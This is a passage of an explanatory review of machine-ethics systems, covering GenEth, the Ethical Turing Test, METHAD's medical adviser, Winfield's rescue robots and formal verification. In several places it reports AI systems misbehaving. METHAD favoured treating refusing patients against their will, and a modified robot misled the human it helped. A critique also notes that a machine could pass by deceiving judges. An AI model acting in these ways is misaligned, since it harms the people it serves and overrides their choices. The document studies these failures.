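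Anderson and Anderson had presented explicit principles as a way for machines to justify their actions. But Liao and colleagues wrote that the robot could not yet explain its choices, because much of the knowledge behind them was implicit in the scores, the decision tree and the training cases.

They added a system of formal argumentation, in which arguments can attack one another. Each action that satisfies at least one duty has an argument in its favour. If a clause makes one action preferable to another, it provides an attack on the less preferable one. In the refusal example, warning has no attackers, so it is justified. The robot can explain that it rejected charging because warning does more to prevent harm, which matters more than staying ready for use.

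The same method can handle conflicting perceptions. In a second example, the robot's sensor readings show its battery as both low and fully charged. Liao and colleagues add a perception for an abnormal battery and a rule that a full reading counts against a low one only if the battery is normal. The battery is abnormal in this example, so the robot infers that it is low. Charging now scores +2 on readiness instead of +1, but warning still ranks first.

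When worked out by hand, one comparison between actions changes from the first example to the second, although Liao and colleagues say that the comparisons stay the same apart from the new situation's label. In the first example, waiting for tasks is preferable to charging. In the second, the two actions tie, because charging is 3 better on readiness, enough to satisfy a clause that favours it, while the original clause still favours waiting. The tie doesn't affect the robot's choice here, but it could if no medicine were due.

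### A circle in the robot's principle

The ten clauses also have gaps. One makes an action preferable if it is at least 2 better on preventing immobility, even if it is as much as 4 worse on preventing harm. The clause allows a loss of at most 1 on commitments and 2 on doing good, but sets no limit on the other duties. No clause favours the other action when the difference on immobility is that large. The robot could therefore put movement first if it had to choose between getting a patient to move and preventing severe harm. The published examples don't include this situation, and the decision tree may never produce those scores.

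A more general problem is that this principle's one-way preferences can form a circle. The scores below are invented, and the three actions are equal on commitments and readiness.

| Action | Minimising harm | Doing good | Minimising non-interaction | Autonomy | Preventing immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *B* | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| *C* | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

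Worked through by hand, the clauses give these results:

- *A* is preferable to *B*, because it is 1 better on preventing immobility and no worse on interaction or autonomy.
- *B* is preferable to *C*, because it is 1 better on preventing harm and loses no more than 1 on doing good and on immobility.
- *C* is preferable to *A*, because it is 1 better on interaction and loses no more than 1 on doing good and on autonomy.

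No clause favours the reverse of any of these preferences, so the 2018 definition cannot turn them into ties. Each clause is reasonable by itself, but GenEth's learning loop checks only the pairs in its training cases and never checks whether the preferences between pairs form an ordering.

In the argumentation system, each of the three actions would face an attack it could not defeat, so none would be justified. The robot's sorting routine would still have to put one first, and which one could depend on the order in which it compared them.

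## How well learned advisers agreed with ethicists, 2014–2024

GenEth's learning loop checks a principle only against its training cases, so Anderson and Anderson also compared the program's answers with those of ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine can think by comparing its conversation with a person's. In their version, an ethicist and the program choose between the same two actions, and the program passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, though they did not say how many that is.

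### Twenty-eight questions for five ethicists

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, refusals of treatment like those in MedEthEx, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned a separate principle for each domain. Seventeen of the questions were training cases. The driving questions were the six training cases described earlier plus two new ones, one about a driver slightly over the speed limit and the other about a driver who starts to brake for a hay bale, with no mention of a vehicle behind.

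Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. The project's own ethicist agreed with the program every time, while the other four disagreed with it on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions. Without the project's ethicist, 95 of 112 answers (85%) matched.

Anderson and Anderson point out that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on every question, and they see this as evidence of a consensus. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and at least one disagreed on each of the other 11. There were 17 disagreements in total, with never more than two on any one question, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five must have had one.

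| Number of questions | All five ethicists, for and against the program | The four outside ethicists |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5–0 | 4–0 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3–1 |
| 6 | 3–2 | 2–2 |

On six questions, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program only because the project's own ethicist did. The outside ethicists split evenly on those questions, which may be the kind of genuine disagreement that the Andersons don't want machines to decide.

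Refusal of treatment was the most disputed domain. Anderson and Anderson reply that it is so ethically sensitive that a machine is unlikely to be used there anyway, and that agreement was clearer in the three domains better suited to autonomous systems. But the team had worked on this dilemma longest, and had chosen the original four patients because it believed that experts agreed about them.

The 88% also combines training cases with new ones. Agreement on the 11 new questions could be anywhere from 69%, if all 17 disagreements were about them, to 100%, if none were. As a crude comparison, a program that memorised the 17 training verdicts and tossed a coin for the rest would, on average, match the project's ethicist on 80% of the questions. GenEth matched the ethicist on all of them, so it did learn something beyond its training cases, but the difference is five or six questions.

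Anderson and Anderson expected a better result if they reworded the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. Rewording might correct some misreadings, but it would also encourage the ethicists to see each case in the program's terms. The program compares numbers that somebody has assigned to a case the ethicists read as a sentence, and part of what needs testing is whether those numbers describe the case correctly.

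A small change in those numbers can change the verdict for the driver slightly over the limit. The earlier hand calculation assumed that the two actions differed by 2 on speed, and the car took control. If the speeding is so mild that they differ by only 1, the principle favours both actions.

### Repeating the test after an addition

Anderson and Anderson meant the test to be repeated, since a rising number of matches would be evidence that a principle was improving, and they called the 2014 test its first incarnation. A later summary of the project, from when they were using GenEth to develop the eldercare robot's principle, gives the same result of 123 matches out of 140.

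The printed driving principles allow a small comparison between earlier and later stages of learning. Applied by hand, the principle learned from the first case gives the correct answer in two of the six driving cases. The principles learned from two and three cases are each correct in three, the one learned from four cases is correct in four, and the one learned from all six is correct in six. That last result was guaranteed because the principle was trained on all six cases. To measure improvement, the Andersons would have needed to test the earlier and later principles on the same new cases.

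A program's total agreement score can stay the same even when its answers change. For example, an added case might correct two answers and make two others wrong. An agreement test shows the effect of an addition only if the results list which answers changed.

### Objections to judging a machine by its answers

The Andersons took their idea from the moral Turing test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000. In that test, a judge discusses moral questions with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

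Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that imitation is the wrong basis for judging moral performance, even if the test uses situations in which someone would be morally accountable. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by giving acceptable answers for bad reasons, and it could pass while behaving less well than it can. They would replace the test with verification, in which designers build a transparent reasoning process that reliably indicates in advance how the system will act.

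GenEth does not pretend to be a person, so deception is a minor concern. Bad reasoning is a more serious one, because two programs can give the same 28 answers for different reasons and then disagree about the next question. Reading the clauses revealed the contradictions described earlier, which an agreement score of 88% does not show. GenEth's written principles therefore suit the kind of checking that Arnold and Scheutz recommend, although the Andersons relied on the agreement test to evaluate the program.

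Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that versions of the test measure how well a machine converses, although morality is mainly about actions. The questions in the Ethical Turing Test are about actions, but a person describes each situation and the program only has to choose an answer. No questionnaire tests whether the eldercare robot notices that a patient has refused medicine, which it must do before it can apply its principle.

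A program can also give good answers without passing for a person. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, 2024) reports that 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by the language model GPT-4 above those by people when they did not know who had written them. When asked to identify the source, they did better than chance, so the model failed the test. They may have recognized its answers because these seemed better than a person's. The Ethical Turing Test avoids this problem because it compares verdicts and nobody has to guess the source. But it counts every disagreement against the program, even when the ethicist is wrong.

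In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defends the test as a sufficient condition, arguing that passing such a behavioural test is good evidence that a machine can act morally. On this view, failing proves little, so GPT-4's failure in Aharoni's study does not count against the test. Bohn's *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* followed a year later.

The disagreement is partly about what each side wants to know. Bohn asks whether an artificial intelligence can act morally, which people usually judge in one another by observing behaviour. Arnold and Scheutz want designers to be able to predict what a system will do in situations that nobody has tried. Someone who has just added a rule to a program needs to make that kind of prediction, and 28 matching answers would not enable them to do so.

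### METHAD and its map of causes

*METHAD*, published in 2022 by Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, describes an algorithm that advises for or against a medical intervention. The algorithm covers a much wider range of cases than MedEthEx, including those involving children, unconscious patients and requests for futile treatment. It answers with a number from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).

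The team did not use inductive logic programming, the method behind MedEthEx and GenEth. Hein (2024) explains in *On the Epistemic Functions of Neural Network Models in Cognitive Science* that the method struggles with inexact or contradictory data, and that experts can be expected to give conflicting answers about clinical cases. GenEth has to resolve a contradiction before it can learn a principle, whereas a system that learns graded answers can give a value between conflicting ones.

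METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a graph in which each node stands for a concept and each link has a weight between −1 and +1. A positive weight means one concept increases the other, and a negative weight means one reduces the other. The map has 12 input nodes for the facts of the case, eight intermediate nodes for concepts such as autonomy, beneficence, and following the patient's wish, and one output node for the recommendation.

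The program updates the nodes in steps. The value *A* of node *i* at the next step is:

*A*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *f*(Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *A*ⱼ(*t*)), where *f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*x* − *b*)))

The program multiplies the value of each connected node by the weight *w* of its link and adds up the results. The function *f* then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The function's midpoint is *b*, and *r* determines how steeply it rises. The program repeats this until the values settle or it reaches 50 steps.

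A one-step calculation with invented numbers shows how an added link can change the verdict. Suppose that a treatment's benefit is 0.9 with a weight of 0.8, and its harm is 0.1 with a weight of −0.6. The sum is 0.66. If *r* is 5 and *b* is 0.5, the recommendation is 0.69, in favour of treatment. The designer then adds a link from the patient's wish, which is −1 because he refuses. If this link has a weight of 0.1, the recommendation falls to 0.57, still in favour of treatment. If it has a weight of 0.3, the recommendation falls to 0.33 and the verdict turns against treatment. Whether adding the patient's wish changes the verdict therefore depends on the weight somebody chooses for the link.

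### What METHAD asks about a patient

The user answers 20 questions about the patient's health, the likely benefits and harms of the intervention, the patient's ability to make decisions, any advance directive, and the views of a surrogate such as a relative. Two more questions cover how the patient feels about risk and whether a longer life or a better one matters more to them.

The patient's answer about risk changes how much weight the program gives each probability. The program replaces a probability *p* with *dp* / (*dp* + 1 − *p*), where *d* depends on the patient's attitude. For someone willing to take high risks for high gains, *d* is 4 for benefits and 0.5 for harms. By hand calculation, a 50% chance of benefit then counts as 80%, and a 50% chance of harm counts as 33%. For a patient who prefers low risk and low gain, the two values of *d* are swapped. Two patients with the same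 illness and prospects can therefore get different recommendations, which seems right if the answers reflect their own values. However, the designers set the size of the adjustment, choosing the values of *d* from experience with the model.

METHAD leaves out justice, the fourth biomedical principle. The team found no consensus on how to distribute medical resources fairly, and Hein adds that the rules differ between countries. The Andersons had postponed adding the same duty for a similar reason.

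### Fitting 96 numbers to 69 cases

The team collected 69 cases from books on medical ethics and took the correct answers from the books where it could. For the rest, its own ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend.

The program had to learn a weight for each of the 54 links and values of *r* and *b* for each of the 21 nodes, 96 numbers in all. Hein describes the evolutionary algorithm that found them. It starts with 30 mostly random sets of numbers and measures how far each set's recommendations are from the ethicists' answers. It then selects seven sets as parents, combines them into new sets and makes small random changes. It repeats this for 1,000 generations.

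To test the result, the team divided the cases into three groups of 23. It trained the program on two groups and tested it on the third, repeating this until each group had been used for testing. Because the algorithm involves chance, the team trained ten versions each time and averaged their results. A recommendation counted as correct if it was on the same side of 0.5 as the ethicists' answer.

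| Measure | 46 training cases | 23 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ethicists | 92% | 75% |
| Average distance from their answer | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Agreement with a standard function in place of the learned ones | 50% | 50% |

Hein calls the drop from 92% to 75% a classic sign of overfitting, which means that a model has learned peculiarities of its training cases that do not apply to others. This is to be expected because the model had more adjustable numbers than training cases. The versions also varied widely on the test cases, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so a hospital that trained the program once might get a much better or worse adviser than average.

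METHAD's 75% may still reflect a harder test than GenEth's 88%, since all of METHAD's test cases were new and they covered many kinds of dilemma. But METHAD's test included no outside ethicists. Hein notes that answers from more ethicists would show how far METHAD's errors exceed ordinary disagreement between experts. In the Andersons' test, the outside ethicists agreed with GenEth on 75% to 89% of the questions, so some disagreement is likely whoever supplies the answers.

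The percentages also don't show how far a recommendation is from the ethicists' answer. If their answer is 0.6, a recommendation of 0.45 counts as wrong although it is close. If their answer is 1, a recommendation of 0.55 counts as right although it is further off.

### A refusal the program wanted to override

METHAD performed particularly poorly on cases where competent patients refuse highly beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness refusing a blood transfusion. In these cases, its recommendations were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers, so they were much too favourable to treating people against their will.

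The error came from the training cases, many of which paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat. The program had seen too few cases to learn that a competent patient's refusal can override these benefits. The error shrank after the team added altered copies of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor.

The case of the antibiotic patient showed the same problem in MedEthEx. Both systems listed respect for autonomy as a duty from the start, but they gave it too little weight without example cases in which autonomy decided the outcome.

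The effects of METHAD's correction are harder to trace because, as in Guarini's network, all the verdicts depend on the same set of numbers. Giving more weight to a competent patient's refusal could also change the recommendations for patients who are only partly capable of deciding, or who want a treatment that will not help them. To find out, the team would need to compare the recommendations for all 69 cases before and after the change.

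Hein shows how the map's values change when the program handles the transfusion correctly. At first, the patient's best interest dominates and the recommendation to treat rises. As the node for following the patient's wish becomes stronger, the recommendation falls below 0.5 and stays there. The function for autonomy helps explain this. It is almost a step function, switching on only if the patient is both an adult and capable of deciding. It has much the same effect as the stretched autonomy scale in the hand-built weighted version of MedEthEx, but METHAD learned it from its cases.

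In another case, the program's recommendation never settles. A woman with multiple sclerosis signed an order against resuscitation many years ago and has now attempted suicide. Her husband wants the doctors to continue treating her. The nodes for her directive, her best interest and her husband's wish keep counteracting one another, and the recommendation moves up and down between 0 and 0.3. The ethicists' answer was 0.4, so the program stays on the same side of 0.5 as they do. If the range had crossed 0.5, the advice would have depended on the step at which the program stopped. Hein says that most cases do settle, and thinks the movement reflects the dilemma well.

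### What more agreement would leave open

Meier and colleagues list 26 published commentaries on the project. Their reply to some of these also discusses whether anyone should want machine intelligence to make ethical decisions. The team had already raised doubts of its own. Research on procedural justice suggests that people care as much about how a decision is made as about the result, so a patient might object to METHAD's advice even if it always matched the ethicists'. The team concedes that METHAD's process will be less transparent than a good discussion among skilled ethicists.

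The choice of questions can also cause errors. The team imagines a version that does not ask whether a treatment would reduce the patient's quality of life. It would learn to recommend treatment whenever it added enough time and the patient consented, even if the patient would spend the added time in excruciating pain. More training cases would not help, because the program could not represent what made them different. GenEth would at least report a contradiction. METHAD would produce a compromise between the cases, and its designers would have to notice the larger errors and work out the cause.

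METHAD's designers can add such a node or link, and can change the map to suit another country's laws. Hein suggests training separate maps on the answers of ethicists from different cultures or institutions and comparing the results. He thinks the program is not ready for hospitals but could help train medical students. The team intends any use in the foreseeable future to support human judgement and to let people override the advice.

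## Robots that simulate the outcomes of their actions under ranked laws, 2014–2021

METHAD relies on its user to estimate how much good or harm a treatment will do. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that estimate the consequences of their own actions by simulating them. The robots deal with simple dangers, such as a person about to walk into a hole, and follow a few rules that rank human safety first.

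### How the robot chooses

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the simulator a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats four steps:

1. List the actions the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each action, along with the movements of any people nearby.
3. Score the outcome for the robot and for each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
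4. Choose an action and pass it to the controller.

In their example, a robot and a human are both approaching a hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

The team proposed a two-part rule for choosing an action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it should turn right, because a slow collision is less dangerous for the human than falling into the hole, even though the robot would be safer standing still.

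### One human in danger, then two

The team tested the design with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. An overhead tracking system gave the robot everyone's position, and a laptop ran the simulations. Every half second, the program simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. It simulated a human as continuing in a straight line at the same speed.

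Other e-pucks stood in for the humans. They could not detect the hole, but they turned away from anything they were about to hit, so the robot could save one by moving into its path.

| Humans in danger | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | The robot went round the hole to its goal every time |
| One | Not reported | The robot saved the human every time |
| Two | 33 | It saved one human in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14 |

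The breakdown of the 33 runs comes from Winfield's own account on Robohub, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). In videos of the 14 failures, the robot had time to save one human but sometimes started toward one, detected the danger to the other almost immediately, and turned round. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the robot could change its decision every half second because the engine ran continuously.

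The robot saved somebody in 58% of runs, largely by luck. The team had placed both humans at the same distance from the hole, but timing and position varied slightly between runs. If the engine happened to detect one human's danger first, the robot committed itself early enough to help. A different starting arrangement could therefore give a very different success rate.

The rules stayed the same between the second trial and the third, but the situation changed, and the robot went from saving everyone to sometimes saving no one. The example at the start, of the patient who had heard a false rumour, illustrates the same distinction between changing the rules and changing the situation. An experiment on added rules would have kept the two humans and added, for example, a rule to finish one rescue before starting another. Worked through by hand, this rule would make no difference when only one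 human is in danger. With two in danger, it could change the result from saving nobody to saving somebody in at most 14 of the 33 runs.

Winfield decided against adding any rule for choosing between the humans. He thought ethicists should make that choice, and he wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. Even a seemingly technical rule, such as finishing the first rescue, favours whichever person the robot detects first.

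The two-part rule would not have settled the dilemma either, because it doesn't say how to combine the danger to several people. A hand calculation with the scores from the hole example shows this. Intercepting one human gives a danger score of 4 for that human and 10 for the other, while standing still gives 10 for both. If the program adds the scores, each rescue totals 14 and standing still totals 20, so the robot should save somebody but has no reason to prefer either human. If the program considers only the person who is worst off, every action scores 10. The humans are then "equally safe" whatever the robot does, so under the rule it should protect itself.

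### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the design to Nao, the humanoid robot that the Andersons had used for medication reminders. They programmed it with the three laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which say roughly this:

1. A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
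2. A robot must obey human orders, unless this conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Vanderelst and Winfield used these laws because they explicitly govern how robots behave toward people, but did not claim that they are the right laws.

A second Nao played the human. The arena contained two tables, A and B, and the team designated one as dangerous. About once a second, the first robot used the human's gaze to work out which table the human was heading for. It then simulated going to each table and, if the human was moving, to three points on the human's path. Both robots stopped when they came within half a metre of each other, so the first robot could protect the human by blocking the way.

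| Experiment | Situation | Robot's path | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's goal is B, which is dangerous, and the human stands still | Goes to A instead | Third Law |
| 2 | The same, but the human orders the robot to go to B | Goes to B | Second Law over Third |
| 3 | The human walks toward A, which is dangerous, and the robot's goal is B | Heads toward A, stops the human, then goes to B | First Law over Third |
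| 4 | The same, but the human orders the robot to go to B | Stops the human, then goes to B | First Law over Second |

All three laws were active in every experiment. The team used the same code throughout and changed only the robots' goals, the orders and the location of the danger. The changes in the robot's path therefore came from changes in its situation, as in the e-puck trials.

The experiments are still informative about the ranking because laws conflict in three of them. The next table shows what the robot would do under each possible ranking, worked out by hand assuming that a higher law always overrides a lower one. Experiment 1 is omitted because every ranking gives the same result.

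| Ranking, highest law first | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Second, Third | Obeys | Saves the human | Saves the human |
| First, Third, Second | Disobeys | Saves the human | Saves the human |
| Second, First, Third | Obeys | Saves the human | Leaves the human |
| Second, Third, First | Obeys | Leaves the human | Leaves the human |
| Third on top, in either order | Disobeys | Leaves the human | Leaves the human |

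Only Asimov's ranking gives all the results the team observed. Swapping the top two laws would change only the result of experiment 4, and swapping the bottom two would change only the result of experiment 2, so the team needed both experiments to establish the order.

### How one number stands for three laws

The program does not store the ranking as a list. It calculates a single score for each action, starting with how far the human and the robot would each end up from the danger. If *d* is that distance in metres, the safety value is:

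safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the dangerous table itself and 0.92 half a metre away. What happens next depends on the human's safety:

- If it is 0.75 or less, it becomes the action's whole score, and the program ignores orders and the robot's own safety.
- If it is above 0.75, the score combines the robot's safety with a term for obedience. The gap between obeying and disobeying is larger than anything the robot could gain by staying safe.

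Vanderelst and Winfield designed the formula so that the robot would disobey an order if obeying would be catastrophic for the human. For lesser dangers, however, a hand calculation shows that the First Law does not always take priority. If the human would end up 0.3 metres from the danger, for example, the safety value is 0.62. If the robot could prevent this only by ending up 0.2 metres from the danger, that action would score at most 0.38, so the robot would leave the human at risk to avoid a greater risk to itself.

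An order makes the problem worse. An action that disobeys it scores less than 0.25 even if everybody is perfectly safe, so the robot would obey and leave the human 0.3 metres from the danger. The experiments did not reveal this because the human always walked straight to the dangerous table, which gave a predicted safety of 0.08. A designer could fix the problem by adding 3 to the score of every action that keeps the human's safety above 0.75, so that these actions would always outscore the rest.

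Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, changed one line of the scoring code in a similar robot. In a game, the robot then competed with the human it had been helping or pointed the human to the wrong answer.

The Andersons had rejected Asimov's laws because the laws can conflict. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, replied that the Andersons resolve conflicts by reordering duties from case to case, and that designers could do the same with Asimov's laws. This only loosely describes the Andersons' method, because their programs compare the sizes of duty differentials instead of reordering a list. The reply also leaves out the conflict the e-pucks faced, in which two humans are in danger and the robot can save only one. The First Law then conflicts with itself, so reordering the three laws doesn't help.

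### Laws written as explicit rules

Combining everything into one number also makes a decision hard for people to understand and hard to verify. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore replaced the formula with explicit rules. Their program compares the robot's possible tasks two at a time, using these measures in order:

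1. How far the human would be from danger (First Law).
2. How close the robot would get to the place it had orders to reach (Second Law).
3. How far the robot would be from danger (Third Law).
4. A supplementary rule, if the team has switched it on.

The program moves down the list only if two tasks tie. They tie on a measure if both are good enough, for example if both keep the human more than 1.5 metres from the danger. This prevents small changes in sensor readings from changing the robot's behaviour too much.

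Bremner and colleagues point out that a higher threshold for the robot's distance from danger could make it more likely to protect itself. A designer can therefore change a verdict by adjusting a threshold, without changing the laws, much as the Andersons could by changing the score for notifying an overseer.

If the controller's own suggestions would all let the human get too close to danger, a separate planner adds three new tasks, each of which involves going to a point where the robot could intercept the human. A recorder logs the simulated outcomes, the comparisons and the rule that the program applied, so that people can reconstruct each decision.

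The team first switched off the supplementary rules, repeated the four Nao experiments and described one representative trial of each. The robot again followed the laws in order of priority. The last experiment was harder than the original because the human ordered the robot to the dangerous table while walking toward it. The robot first stopped the human, putting the First Law ahead of the Second, and then went to the dangerous table as ordered, putting the Second ahead of the Third.

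### A rule added below the Third Law

The fifth experiment is the only one in this line of work that compares a robot's behaviour with and without an added rule. There are two supplementary rules, both about the quality of an interception:

- **Rule 4a:** if the human is far from danger, prefer the point where the robot would have longer to wait for the human.
- **Rule 4b:** if the human is close to danger, prefer the point that requires less walking.

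A long wait leaves room for errors in the predicted walking times. A short walk reduces the chance that the robot will fall over.

Bremner and colleagues repeated the rescue experiment with these rules switched on, and the human was far enough from the danger for rule 4a to apply. Without rule 4a, the robot had chosen the earliest interception point and, because of errors in the simulated times, had approached the human from the side. The rule made it choose the next point along, where it stood directly in the human's path but stopped the human much closer to the danger.

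The team also reduced both danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that the supplementary rules would work in such a small arena. Assuming the interception points stayed in roughly the same places, we can use the published rules to separate the effect of the rule change from that of the lower thresholds by hand.

| Danger thresholds | Without rule 4a | With rule 4a |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | Earliest point | Earliest point |
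| 1 metre | Tie between two points | Next point along |

At 1.5 metres, the Third Law favours the earlier of the two points, which keeps the robot further from the danger, so the program never reaches rule 4a. At 1 metre, both points are safe enough for everybody, so they tie under the three laws and rule 4a decides between them. The robot's path changed only because the team made both changes together.

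Rule 4a can affect only the choices that the rules above it leave open, but it still moved the rescue closer to the danger. The harm rule in the earlier medical example was limited in the same way, because it ranked below the autonomy rule.

### Proving what a program will do

A handful of trials covers very few of the situations a robot might meet. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues used model checking, which exhaustively searches a program's possible states. The model checker supplies every combination of inputs the program could receive, tests whether a stated property always holds, and reports a counterexample if it doesn't.

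Dennis, Fisher and colleagues first applied this to an unmanned aircraft. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, they extended the software agent that controls the aircraft so that it could compare plans ethically and carry out the best one it had. They developed the approach further in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). The program treats normal flight as ethical and uses its ranked principles only when something unexpected forces it to find a new plan. The order of the principles can depend on the context.

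An invented example, worked through by hand, shows how such a ranking determines the choice. An aircraft losing power can land on a busy road, land in a field of crops, or cross closed airspace to reach an empty runway.

| Ranking, highest principle first | Chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Spare people, spare property, obey the rules of the air | Cross closed airspace |
| Spare people, obey the rules of the air, spare property | Land in the field |

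The team proved that the program carries out a plan it has classed as unethical only when it has no ethical plan. If every plan violates some principle, it chooses the least unethical one. This property holds for both rankings in the table, although the aircraft goes to a different place under each, because the current ranking determines which plan counts as least unethical. The proof therefore can't show that the ranking is right, only that the program follows it. The system was hypothetical, and its developers wrote it in a specialised programming language.

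### The rescue robot on a grid

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the e-puck experiment as a program that a model checker could search. The program has a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At every step, two humans each have a 50% chance of moving toward the hole, and the robot can move to any square.

The e-pucks had used numerical scoring. Dennis and Fisher explain that the team converted this into logical reasoning about how severe an outcome is and who suffers it. The program first keeps only the actions that are best for the humans, then chooses the ones among them that are best for the robot.

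The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because they sometimes do. If the hole lies between the robot and a human, the robot cannot reach the human in time. The team then proved a narrower property for each human, that the human never falls into the hole if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to the human.

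The researchers had not expected to prove this for both humans, since the robot should sometimes have to choose between them. They traced the result to the robot's first move, which always took it to the same far corner. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second human whenever both were in danger, so the property did not require the robot to save that human. Further analysis found that the first human never fell in, while the second fell in 71.9% of the time. Choosing at random between equally good first moves would have changed the outcome under the same ethical rules.

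To keep the layout from affecting the results, the team also tested the ethical part of the program alone. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. By a hand count, that makes 65,536 combinations. The model checker proved that the program selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action would do so too. It also proved that the program selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action would put a human or the robot in the hole or involve a human in a collision.

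These proofs confirm that the program follows the intended ranking, even when the results are unattractive. For example, the robot would destroy itself to avoid a gentle collision with a human. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot make an exception for this case, because it ranks outcomes first by who is harmed and only then by how badly. It also evaluates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that an action may lead to a situation with no ethical options.

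### Checking the robot's own rules

The grid program was a reconstruction of the e-puck software. Bremner and colleagues brought the proof closer to a real robot by automatically translating the Nao's decision rules into a form that the model checker could search. They checked one property for each law, comparing the task that the program chose with an alternative:

- **First Law:** the alternative would not keep the human significantly safer.
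- **Second Law:** if the alternative would take the robot closer to the place it had orders to reach, it would also put the human in more danger.
- **Third Law:** if the alternative would be safer for the robot, it would either leave the robot much further from that place or put the human in more danger.

With two tasks, the search covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute for each property. With three, the team stopped it after a week without a result. The model checker was trying every set of comparisons, including impossible ones in which task A is safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. After the team ruled these out, the model had about 1.7 million states and each property took roughly three days to prove.

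A fourth property, that the program always chooses a task, also failed because of the impossible comparisons. If the preferences form a circle, no task is best and the program chooses nothing. The team could prove this property only after excluding circles, which it argued informally cannot occur with real distances.

That argument is convincing for these rules. The program treats all distances beyond the threshold as equally good and ranks the rest by size, so each measure always ranks the tasks consistently. GenEth's principle for the eldercare robot did allow circular rankings, because losses small enough to ignore in one comparison could add up over several.

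Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner generates three, but in the rescue experiments the robot compared five because the two tables remained options. The search did not cover five tasks, although there is no obvious reason why the result should fail with five, since all the comparisons are between pairs.

They believe this was the first robot whose ethical reasoning had been formally verified. The proof covers the choice between tasks, given the simulator's predictions. It does not show that the predictions are right or that the planner will generate a good task. Winfield wrote in 2025 that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

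### What to check again after a change

A proof applies to one version of the rules. The table shows which of Bremner and colleagues' three properties would still hold after various changes. It was worked out by hand and assumes that the designer programs each change correctly.

| Change | First Law property | Second Law property | Third Law property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule below the Third Law | Holds | Holds | Holds |
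| Swap the Second and Third Laws | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Swap the First and Second Laws | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Add a new law above the First | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A property can fail even when the program is correct. If a designer ranks the robot's safety above obedience, the robot should refuse an order that would endanger it, but the old Second Law property forbids refusing. The designer has to rewrite the property before running the check again.

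Properties that still hold may also need rewriting. After the same swap, the Third Law property would still allow a robot to endanger itself to follow an order, although the new ranking does not. The check would pass but no longer test what the designer wanted.

The proofs do not detect some changes. None of the three properties concerns rules 4a and 4b, so a programmer could swap the two by accident and every proof would still succeed. Reducing the danger threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre also leaves the proofs intact, because the model checker covers every possible result of comparing two tasks, whatever threshold produced it. Yet this reduction helped to move the rescue closer to the danger. A designer who changes a threshold therefore needs to repeat the experiments with the robot, since repeating the proofs would not show the effect.

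### Rules that change with the context

Vanderelst and Winfield suggested in 2016 that one robot could have several versions of its ethical rules and switch between them as circumstances or users changed. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) showed how to verify such a system. Each context has a guard, a logical formula that should be true when the system is in that context. When a guard becomes true, the program updates the relevant part of its rules or model. A model checker can then verify that the rules for every context respect the values that matter most to the people affected.

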